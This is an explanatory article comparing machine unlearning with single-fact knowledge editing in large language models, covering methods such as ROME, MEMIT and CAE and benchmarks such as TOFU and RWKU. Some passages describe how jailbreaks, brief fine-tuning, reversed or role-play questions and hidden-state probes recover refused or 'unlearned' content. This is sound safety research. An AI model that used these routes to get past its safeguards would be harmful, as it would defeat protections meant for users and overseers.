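# Unlearning behaviours and bodies of knowledge, compared with editing single facts, in large language models

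## Unlearning, forget sets and the sizes of target

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses something it has learned. It began as a way to delete one person's data from a model already trained on it. Since about 2022, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the targets have grown to include a whole book series, virology that might help someone build a weapon, and a tendency to answer abusively. A related technique, knowledge editing, changes a model's answer about a single fact. Both techniques alter a trained model and can remove the same sentence from its answers, so it helps to specify exactly what each should remove.

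### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This computation depends on numbers called weights. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion of them.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes how training sets the weights of neural networks in general. The weights start at random values. The model makes a prediction, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the right answer, and each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives the direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. For a language model, the right answer is the token that actually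 came next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Pretraining Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and runs the same procedure briefly on a smaller set of examples, usually to make the model follow instructions or adopt a certain manner. Eldan and Russinovich used about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning to try to make the model forget the Harry Potter books. Many unlearning methods for language models are fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

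Pretraining mostly leaves general patterns in the weights, but models also memorise some texts whole. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it reproduced the rest of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that, throughout the book, the model gives the author's next token a much higher probability than the alternatives, so its output tracks the memorised text. Even so, an engineer cannot find chapter one in the weights and delete it, because a model, unlike a database, does not store its contents in separate entries, as Bogen, Cooper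 and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

### Unlearning as data deletion

Cao and Yang described the original problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They were concerned with recommendation engines and malware detectors, whose operators might need to honour a user's deletion request or undo the effect of samples that an attacker had planted in the training data. To measure how completely a system had forgotten the data, they compared it with one retrained from scratch without that data and counted how often the two made the same predictions on the same inputs.

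For simple algorithms, a shortcut can produce a model that makes the same predictions as one retrained without the deleted data. A classifier that works from counts can store those counts, subtract the deleted sample's contribution from each and recompute its probabilities. For Zozzle, a JavaScript malware detector, this took about a second, while retraining took more than a day.

A training example's influence can't be directly subtracted from a neural network. Each training step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier steps, so every update after a given example implicitly depends on it. Bourtoule and colleagues instead defined the goal of unlearning by its result. If *D* is the training set and *A* is the training procedure, the original model is *A*(*D*). Retraining without the forget set *F* (here, the part of *D* to delete) gives *A*(*D* \ *F*), the retraining reference. An unlearning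 method starts from *A*(*D*) and should return a model identical or close to that reference. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still defines the task this way.

"The same" needs a careful definition because training is partly random. Data arrives in shuffled batches, so two runs on identical data can end with different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions, and count unlearning as exact when it can produce the same models as retraining, each with the same probability. Approximate unlearning only has to come close. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, tests for closeness by the standard that any measurement should give about the same result on the unlearned model as on the retrained one.

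Retraining is the obvious way to get the reference, but it takes 184,000 GPU-hours each time, which makes it impractical for individual requests. It is also open to criticism as an ideal. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that for certain tasks, a system that imitates retraining perfectly lets an attacker who controls very few data points reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions.

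### The forget and retain objective

With the reference out of reach, methods for language models work towards something they can compute. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a commonly used form, a sum of two losses:

minimise over θ: forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

Here θ is all the model's weights, and minimising means searching for the weights that make the sum smallest. Both terms use the usual training loss, ℓ(*y* | *x*; θ), which is small when a model with weights θ assigns the response *y* a high probability after the prompt *x*.

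The forget loss is the average of ℓ(*y*′ | *x*; θ) over the forget set, where *y*′ is the answer the developer wants the model to give after unlearning. For the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are", *y*′ could be "I don't know" or a pair of invented names. The retain loss is the average of ℓ(*y* | *x*; θ) over the retain set, which contains examples whose ordinary answers *y* the model should keep giving. The number λ, zero or larger, weights the retain loss. If λ is zero, no term in the sum protects the model's other abilities. The survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, includes an optional third term that penalizes moving away from the original weights.

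Gradient ascent can be used when no *y*′ is available, which is often the case. It uses the original, unwanted response *y* and sets the forget loss to minus the average of ℓ(*y* | *x*; θ) over the forget set, so minimising the forget loss raises that average. At each step, ordinary training replaces θ with θ − η∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient and η the learning rate, while gradient ascent replaces it with θ + η∇ℓ. Plain gradient ascent uses this forget loss alone, with λ at zero.

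In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) were, as far as they knew, the first to target specific passages for unlearning in a language model. They took 200-token extracts from the pretraining data of the GPT-Neo models and maximised the summed next-token loss on them. On the sentence about Harry's friends, the same procedure would slightly lower the probability of "Ron" at each step. If the model began at 90%, the loss would start near 0.1 and pass 4.6 once the probability fell below 1%. The loss has no upper limit, so it can keep rising as long as training continues, and someone has to choose when to stop. Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once the model could guess its tokens and reproduce its wording no better than it could, on average, for text it had never seen.

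### Four sizes of target

The formula doesn't specify what the forget set represents, so the same two terms can be used for targets of very different sizes. Harry Potter, a regular test case since 2023, provides examples of different sizes.

| Target | Harry Potter version | Sign that the model still has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The text of the novels in the training set | Its behaviour differs from that of a model that never trained on them |
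| One fact | Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione | It completes the sentence correctly |
| A body of knowledge | Everything about the series: characters, plot, spells, places | It can answer questions about any part of the story, however phrased |
| A behaviour | Reciting the novels | Given the start of a passage, it continues word for word |

The deletion definition applies as it stands only when the target is a set of training records, such as the Harry Potter novels, which can be removed from *D* before training again. Liu and colleagues describe the target in Eldan and Russinovich's experiment more broadly, as Potter content wherever the model learned it, including blog posts and news articles. A model retrained without the novels would still be trained on those other sources, and could very likely still identify Ron. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025)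 makes the general point that deleting individual samples often leaves enough signal for a later model to recover the unwanted domain.

A single fact has a subject and an answer, the form that knowledge editing requires, but a body of knowledge does not come as a list of such pairs. Eldan and Russinovich say they aim to break the link between "Harry Potter" and things like "magic" or "Hogwarts", and some of their test prompts name no character. In one, a character's forehead scar starts to burn on the way to the great hall. The original model placed the hall at Hogwarts, while the unlearned model placed it at "the castle".

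Reciting is a behaviour because it is a tendency in what the model produces. Cooper and colleagues measure this tendency by prompting the model with 50 tokens from successive points in a book and computing the probability that it produces the next 50 exactly. They count any probability above one in a thousand as extraction. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance would get them all right only about once in 200 tries.

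A model can stop reciting the Harry Potter books and still know the story, so Lee and colleagues score verbatim and factual recall separately. For verbatim recall, they give the model the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the book's. For factual recall, they ask questions such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son (that there is more in the frying pan). *GROM* (2026), which proposes a fast unlearning method, still reports both scores. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) targets a much broader behaviour than reciting one series of books. It tries to stop models from giving harmful answers, which can occur on almost any topic and don't come from a single text.

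The forget set alone does not determine which target a developer means. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the novels are the forget set and articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki are the retain set, so a successful model forgets the novels but can still list the spells. Eldan and Russinovich also fine-tuned on text drawn from the novels, but they wanted the model to produce nothing from the series when given the name Harry Potter. The two targets differ in scope, the full range of inputs on which the model should change, and a forget set is only a sample of that range.

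### Removal and suppression

Whether a target is removed from the weights is a separate question from how large it is. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" to mean taking the influence of training data out of the model's weights, and the surest way to do that is to train a new model without the data. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whatever the weights contain. Further training can do this, and so can a filter outside the model that catches text before it reaches the user. Bogen and colleagues think most methods called unlearning in generative AI are aimed at suppression.

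Removing training data and suppressing outputs are different goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A filter that blocked every page of Harry Potter would leave the model's copy of the text intact, and might well not satisfy a law that required removing training data. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like from other numbers. Retraining also requires someone to decide which data to leave out. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer might drop every copyrighted image of Spider-Man but keep photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. For Harry Potter, someone would have to decide whether to drop each review or fan essay that quotes a page.

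The forget loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to particular responses. Those probabilities can change either because the knowledge is gone or because the model has become less likely to express it, so the loss can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### Forget sets from outside the training data

In the deletion definition the forget set is part of *D* by construction, but for language models it need not be. A developer who wants a model to stop giving harmful answers seldom knows which training pages taught it to give them, and may not have access to those pages. Yao and colleagues used undesired examples, each of which pairs a prompt, such as a question about the most efficient way to kill people, with a response the model should not give. These pairs need not include prompts from the training corpus or responses from the model. They can come from user reports or red-teaming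 (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output), and Liu and colleagues also allow synthetic text. The examples represent a general concept, so the change has to carry over to similar prompts outside the forget set.

The original standard, a model retrained on *D* \ *F*, no longer works if *F* shares nothing with *D*. *D* \ *F* is then simply *D*, and retraining would produce a model like the one the developer started with, harmful answers included. Yao and colleagues instead aim to move the model's outputs on undesired prompts as far as possible from the undesired responses, while keeping its answers to normal prompts close to the original model's. They assume no examples of good answers, so nonsense in reply to a harmful question counts as success. Some researchers dispute whether work of this kind should be called unlearning. Xu and colleagues conclude that when no training subset defines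 a request, whoever makes it has to state explicitly both the target and the standard for judging the result.

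## How single facts are edited and where editing falls short on larger targets

Knowledge editing changes the answer a model gives about a single fact. Researchers write the fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, *o*′, such as Paris. After a good edit, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded, and still places Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

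*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits a single fact by adding a correction to one weight matrix in one layer. Several methods that researchers later tried for unlearning extend ROME, and its steps help explain why a single fact is a much easier target than a body of knowledge.

### Finding a layer to edit

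A GPT-style model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes these states through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two outputs to every state, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small network with two weight matrices, processes each token's state separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final state.

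Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. The method runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, which obscures what the prompt is about. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cuts the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", from 92.3% to 0.1%. The third run repeats the noisy one but restores the saved state at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information about the answer.

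Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

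### Writing in the new fact

An MLP's first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's state into a vector *k*. Its second matrix, *W*, turns *k* into the output *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the state. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a store, in which *k* is a key that identifies the subject and *v* is a value that encodes the model's information about it. The idea isn't specific to GPT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

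To get the key *k*′ for the Space Needle, the editor runs the model on the name with 50 different snippets of random text in front, and averages the vectors *k* at the name's last token. The new value *v*′ takes more work. With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when inserted at that token. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The final step changes *W* so that *k*′ leads to *v*′:

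Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and the symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The difference *v*′ − *Wk*′ is the desired output minus the layer's current output. *C* is the covariance of the keys, which summarises the directions they usually point in. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. If the columns of a matrix *K* are the sampled keys, then *C* = *KK*ᵀ. Many matrices would send *k*′ to *v*′, and the formula gives the one that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by total squared error. The correction is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix.

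For a two-dimensional example, let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let *k*′ = (1, 0) and *v*′ = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a correction with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding the correction to *W* gives an edited matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

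The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to itself. But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for a nearby key, (0.6, 0.8), which might belong to another subject. That output was (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and is now (0, 1.4), because the key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6 and so receives 0.6 of the change.

The covariance can reduce such side effects. An identity *C* corresponds to a sample with one key at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), so the formula did not account for (0.6, 0.8). If the sample also contained ten copies of (0.6, 0.8), *C* would have rows (4.6, 4.8) and (4.8, 7.4). The same edit would then move that key's output only to about (0.52, 0.88), but it would also move the output of the rarer key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to about (0.65, 0.35). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room to keep keys apart, but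 the editor still protects only what the sample represents.

### What an edit reaches

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts that start out with a low probability. On 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one practically every time, and did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For neighbouring subjects whose correct answer is the old object, that answer was still the more probable one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning on the new fact inserted it just as well but lowered this figure to 40.4%. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

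ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT, which scales to thousands of facts. It solves for many keys and values together and spreads the correction over several layers. Hase and colleagues note that, for a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in editing several layers instead of one.

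If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, related facts should change too. The tower would now be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) called these consequences ripple effects and introduced a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test for them. The questions covered facts that follow logically from the new one, chains of facts, and other names for the subject. The weight-editing methods tested, including ROME and MEMIT, failed to change the related facts consistently. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, did best.

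One reason may be that, under ROME's formula, the correction acts mainly when the model produces a key close to the one for "Space Needle". A question about what a tourist should see in Paris doesn't mention the Space Needle, so the edited association is unlikely to affect the answer. Even when a question names the tower, the edit may not carry over to facts other than its city, because the editor optimised the new value only for that relation.

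### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at different layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

Edits did not work better at the layers that tracing picked out for each fact, though they should have if tracing showed where to intervene. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the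 last.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, by lowering the probability of the true object without specifying a new one. Tracing still added almost nothing, though a fact's location might be expected to matter more for that task. They suggest that because each layer adds to a running total, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This would complicate unlearning, because an edit could change the answer while leaving the weights that produced the old one unchanged.

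*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still use tracing to choose which layers to change for unlearning. That may be a good choice, since the middle layers that tracing favours are good places to edit on average, but it isn't evidence that the change reached the place where the model stored the fact. Hase and colleagues tested only two fairly small models on short English prompts, so the relationship could be different in larger models.

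An edit leaves a pattern in the weights it changes. In the two-dimensional example, both rows of the correction are multiples of the edited key (1, 0), so the correction has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one pattern to identify which layer an editor changed, and uses the edited matrix to identify which relation they changed. Someone who edits a model to hide a fact may therefore leave a clue about what they hid.

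### Deducing a deleted fact

Editing a fact may leave the facts that follow from it out of date. Deletion has a different problem, because the model may still contain facts that imply the deleted one.

Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Ron Weasley's sister is Ginny. The model may still know that Ron's father is Arthur Weasley and that Arthur's daughter is Ginny. A user can ask for those two facts and deduce the third, and a model that reasons in steps can do so unaided. To prevent this, the developer has to delete one of the remaining facts as well, though neither was in the request. The deleted fact can also be deduced through Ron's mother and each of his brothers, and preventing all of these deductions would remove much of what the model knows about the family. The most direct way to recover the fact is to ask the question in reverse ("Whose sister is Ginny?"), which still works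 after a one-directional edit.

This is a failure only if the goal is to remove the fact itself. A developer who had to delete one page about Ron and Ginny has succeeded, even if the model can still deduce the answer.

### Two test beds for larger targets

Applying editing to everything a model knows about a person requires a way to check the result. Most of the studies below check it with two nearly opposite benchmarks.

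In 2024, Maini, Feng and colleagues released TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the whole dataset, then try to make it forget some of the authors. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that because the authors are fictitious, the dataset contains exactly the information there is to forget. Producing a retrained model for comparison also takes little compute. To see what a model should look like after forgetting 10% of the data, researchers fine-tune a fresh copy on the other 90%.

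TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with that reference. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio compares the model's probability for a correct answer with its probabilities for incorrect ones. A statistical test checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the two models. By convention, a *p*-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference. Forgetting too aggressively can therefore score as badly as forgetting too little. A second score, model utility, measures performance on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world.

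*RWKU*, by Jin, Cao and colleagues, instead uses 200 real people, chosen from a list of the most famous as measured by Wikipedia page views. Models already know about these people from pretraining, so no fine-tuning is needed to teach them the facts, but retraining a model without those facts for comparison would be too expensive. The benchmark also supplies no forget set to train on. A developer receives only a request such as "forget Stephen King", with a short description to avoid ambiguity, and has to produce the training examples. Jin and colleagues suggest having the original model write texts about the person.

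To test the result, they provide 13,131 questions about the targets, more than half of them adversarial. Some have the model play a role, for example, and others reverse the question so that the target is the answer. Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. A model made to unlearn Stephen King, for instance, should still be able to answer that Jack Nicholson plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. In their tests of six unlearning methods, models that did not answer a direct question often produced the answer when given a fill-in-the-blank sentence or an adversarial prompt.

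### Editing a fact into a refusal

The simplest way to unlearn with an editor is to replace a fact's object with a refusal. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe unlearning as a special case of editing, in which the model should answer questions in the forget set with some form of "I don't know" and answer all other questions as before. They argue that this is the right target because an instruction-tuned model should respond the same way to a question about something it never learned.

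They compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods. One test used TOFU's questions about the real world, which draw on pretraining, rather than its questions about invented authors, and the forget set contained 40 of them. The scores below measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's reply, from 0 to 1. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that restricts the correction so that it has no effect on a sample of keys to be preserved, just as the first worked edit had no effect on (0, 1). WISE keeps its edits in a side memory.

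| Method | Llama 2 7B, forget set (lower is better) | Llama 2 7B, retain set (higher is better) | Mistral 7B, forget set | Mistral 7B, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The models scored 0.82 and 0.86 before unlearning. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit best balanced forgetting and retention. It was also the most robust when GPT-4 reworded the questions, with its forget score rising only from 0.08 to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that editing methods are strong baselines for unlearning pretrained knowledge. The Mistral results support this less well. Gradient difference beat AlphaEdit there by 0.52 to 0.40 on retain score minus forget score, although it had the advantage of a retain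 set. In a second test, on invented contracts fine-tuned into the models, ordinary unlearning methods mostly did better than editing methods.

ROME failed differently. It erased the forget set but also nearly everything else, because 40 successive corrections changed the weights too much. Li and colleagues fixed this by joining 80 questions in groups of five, which reduced the number of edits from 80 to 16. This works only for unlearning, because any number of questions can share one refusal, while each fact in normal editing needs its own new object. On a scale where 1 means a useless or unchanged model and 2 is ideal, ROME then scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, just behind AlphaEdit at 1.636 and ahead of gradient difference at 1.596.

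The 40 questions in the main test cover separate facts, so success on them shows that an editor can handle a batch of single facts, which is easier than removing everything connected with one subject. Hossain and Kagal came closer to the harder task by editing every question in TOFU's 10% forget set, which covers 20 invented authors with 20 questions each. They also varied the replacement answer. When asked for the title of a popular book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model should answer "dummy", name a wrong book, or say that it has no information about the author's books, depending on the replacement used.

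Only two combinations passed the forget quality test. ROME with "dummy" reached a *p*-value of 0.121, but its model utility fell to 0.153, against 0.614 for the reference model. With either of the longer replacements, ROME damaged the model so badly that it produced no output for many questions. IKE with wrong answers did better, scoring 0.249 for forgetting and 0.473 for utility. However, IKE adds demonstrations to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without those demonstrations gets the old answers back.

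None of the four unlearning methods Hossain and Kagal compared against passed the test, and gradient ascent reduced utility to zero. They interpret their results as showing that editing can make a model forget better than the standard methods do in some settings, but with the same trade-off against general performance. They also cite earlier work that used models' hidden states to recover facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT.

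### Editing everything about one person

A person's name is linked to many facts, and editing each one separately can make the edits interfere with each other. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) uses Jackie Chan as an example. One correction might suppress his birthplace, another his films and another his profession. If the editor computes these corrections independently, they can point in different directions and partly cancel, so the model still produces some of the facts.

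Their method, CAE, needs a list of facts about the person. It takes triples from Wikidata, a public database, turns them into sentences with templates, and has a language model paraphrase them. A selection step drops prompts whose keys add little to the rest. For each remaining prompt, the method looks for a change in the hidden state that leads the model to answer "unknown". A penalty pulls these changes towards their average so that they point in the same direction. The update is the same kind as MEMIT's. About 70 prompts were enough to cover a person, and prompts written by ChatGPT worked about as well as those from Wikidata.

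Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 people from RWKU, making a separate edited model for each. The table gives their averages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Negative preference optimisation is a more stable variant of gradient ascent, and in-context unlearning puts an instruction in the prompt.

| Method | Questions about the target (lower is better) | Questions about neighbours (higher is better) |
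|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| In-context unlearning | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |

Of the editing methods, CAE caused the most forgetting, and it lost about as much neighbouring knowledge as negative preference optimisation did. It needed a single 40 GB graphics card, while full fine-tuning needed two 80 GB cards. On Llama 3.1 the advantage was smaller, with an average of forgetting and neighbour preservation of 72.4 for CAE and 71.7 for negative preference optimisation.

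AlphaEdit was the best editor in the Llama 2 test by Li and colleagues, but here it left most of the target in place. MEMIT, which had ruined Llama 2 in their test, worked fairly well here. This suggests that a ranking of editors on separate facts may not hold when the target is a person. The studies used different models and different kinds of target, so they don't show which of the two methods is better in general.

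CAE also forgets incompletely. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on Llama 3 was 0.09 for direct questions but 0.30 for reversed questions, where the target is the answer. MEMIT scored 0.48 on the reversed questions. This is consistent with ROME's edits, which work in only one direction. Han and colleagues also found in case studies that CAE does worse when a question refers to the person without using the name. CAE takes its keys from the last token of the name, so such a question may never produce them.

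Removing targets one after another can cause side effects. Han and colleagues removed five people in sequence from one model and report that earlier removals held, but their figures also show damage to the model's knowledge of people not yet removed. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the model's score on Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, perhaps because both are martial arts stars. Removing Jackie Chan then lowered the score on Warren, the next person on the list, from 0.76 to 0.26.

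### Erasing the old value

All these methods lead the model to a new answer, but the old value could survive. ZeroUnlearn addresses this by mapping the keys in the forget set to the value for an end-of-text token, so that the model stops instead of answering, and by requiring the layer's new outputs to have no component in the direction of the old values.

In the worked example, the old value was (1, 0). Removing that direction means multiplying the layer's output by a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), which sets the first coordinate to zero. The output (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), and every other fact that used the first coordinate loses that component too. This is drastic with two dimensions, but with thousands of dimensions and 50 facts, at most 50 directions disappear, and Lin and colleagues argue that the remaining directions give the model ample room. Other layers can still supply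 the erased directions, which is one reason to edit several layers.

In tests on 50 facts at a time from the MCF dataset, Lin and colleagues' method reduced the average probability of the original answer in Llama 3.1 to 0%, compared with 24.4% after ROME. For 1,000 facts, they switched to a variant that uses gradient descent and tested it on Llama 3.2. On MCF, the probability fell from 22.1% to 0%, and on reworded questions it fell from 19.6% to 5.1%. The model's score on neighbouring facts dropped from 20.6 to 12.4.

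The same variant did much less on a second dataset, of question-answer pairs, where it lowered the probability of the original answer from 33.8% to 25.3%. That is only slightly better than AlphaEdit's 27.7%, and it leaves three quarters of the probability the method should have removed. The drop to zero on MCF is also less impressive than it would be for facts the model knew well, because the model initially gave the right answers a probability of only 22%.

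### What doesn't fit into triples

An editing method needs a new object to replace the old one, but an unlearning request doesn't specify one. The studies above used refusals, the word "dummy", wrong answers and an end-of-text token, and Hossain and Kagal's results show that the choice can determine whether the model still works afterwards. It also affects what the model learns instead. If the replacement is a wrong book title, the model learns a new falsehood. A model that outputs nothing when given one author's name but responds normally about everyone else behaves differently from a model that was never trained on text about that author.

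An editor also needs a list of the facts to change. Wikidata can provide one for Jackie Chan, and could probably provide a decent one for the characters in Harry Potter. It would be harder to list a model's knowledge of virology, much of which concerns how to do things and why they work. Any list will also leave out some of the target knowledge. For example, Eldan and Russinovich's prompt about the burning scar corresponds to no obvious triple.

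Some targets exist only as running text. A chapter of a novel has no single subject whose last token could provide the key, and in a laboratory protocol the order of the steps and the quantities matter as much as any one statement. KUDA, a method Fang and colleagues developed for such material, keeps part of the editing approach. It uses causal tracing to select MLP layers and changes only their second matrices, but it has no keys or new objects. It trains on passages of text and pushes the model's internal representations of them away from their original values, much as the earlier method RMU pushes them towards a random direction. This makes it closer to the forget and retain objective than to ROME. On MUSE, a benchmark that uses the Harry Potter novels, Fang and colleagues report removing nearly all of the target knowledge with a 3.1% loss of general performance.

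A behaviour fits the triple format even less well. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action, where ROME would normally use the subject's name. ROME can then write a new verdict on that action. But a tendency to judge harshly, or to excuse cruelty, would affect verdicts on many actions, and each would need its own edit.

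Abusive language has no subject that identifies the inputs on which a model should change, because the model can produce abuse about the Space Needle, about Pierre Curie or in reply to a request for a recipe. It also has no object to replace. The civil answer to a question about the Space Needle differs from the civil answer to a request for a recipe, and they share a manner that runs through the whole reply. Compliance with harmful requests has the same structure, but the model may also need to keep every fact involved. It should still be able to explain what bleach and ammonia are, and warn people not to mix them, while refusing to help someone who wants to gas a neighbour.

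## The case for larger targets and the dispute over calling it unlearning

Subjects and behaviours are harder to specify than facts, but they are often what developers most want to remove. Deleting one fact about a virus does little to stop a model from helping to build a bioweapon, just as deleting one insult does little to make it civil. Researchers who share these aims still disagree about whether to call the work unlearning, partly over what a method should guarantee.

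### Reasons to aim at subjects and behaviours

Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests but mostly leaves it able to comply. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals, and a little further fine-tuning can remove the refusals altogether. Some safety researchers therefore argue for scoping, which means limiting a model in a high-stakes setting to the abilities its task requires. A customer-service model with no knowledge of virology can't help someone make a pathogen, whatever the prompt. Scoping could also prevent failures that testers didn't anticipate, if those failures depend on abilities the model no longer has.

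Deleting individual records addresses a narrower threat. In a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, entrants were given a model that guesses people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget some of the faces. If dangerous knowledge came from a few identifiable documents, a developer could leave them out of the training data. Knowledge that a model pieces together from many harmless documents, such as biology and computer science textbooks, is harder to deal with. Skills are another problem, because an ability such as writing code can't be broken down into a list of facts.

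One objection to scoping is that a model may need to have knowledge of harm in order to avoid it. A model that has no knowledge of manipulation won't detect when a user is manipulating it. This suggests removing the tendency to manipulate while keeping knowledge of manipulation. Developers could also label harmful text in the pretraining data, so that the model learns to distinguish good from bad and they can ask for only the good. But the harmful knowledge then stays in the weights, which scoping is supposed to prevent.

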